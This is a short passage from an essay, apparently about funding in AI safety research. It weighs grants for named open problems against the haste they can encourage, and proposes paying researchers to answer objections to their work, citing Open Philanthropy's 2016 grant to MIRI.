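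Grants for named open problems could support the slower work of answering objections, but they can also encourage haste. The commenter who discussed Redwood's imitators said that small grants and training programmes push newcomers to start building something by the third day. The commenter would prefer newcomers to spend six weeks reading and writing about why the work might matter, then two more proposing experiments.

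Funders could also pay defenders for their time. According to Ngo, Open Philanthropy's first grant to MIRI, $500,000 in 2016, was largely compensation for the effort MIRI had put into answering the funder's questions. Most replies would cost far less. At $100 an hour, the 100-hour answer in the model would cost $10,000, so a modest fund could pay for dozens. Payment would help most with objections that a defender could answer but has no reason to. It would help much less with a problem like long, fragile arguments, where defenders have already spent years looking for an answer.
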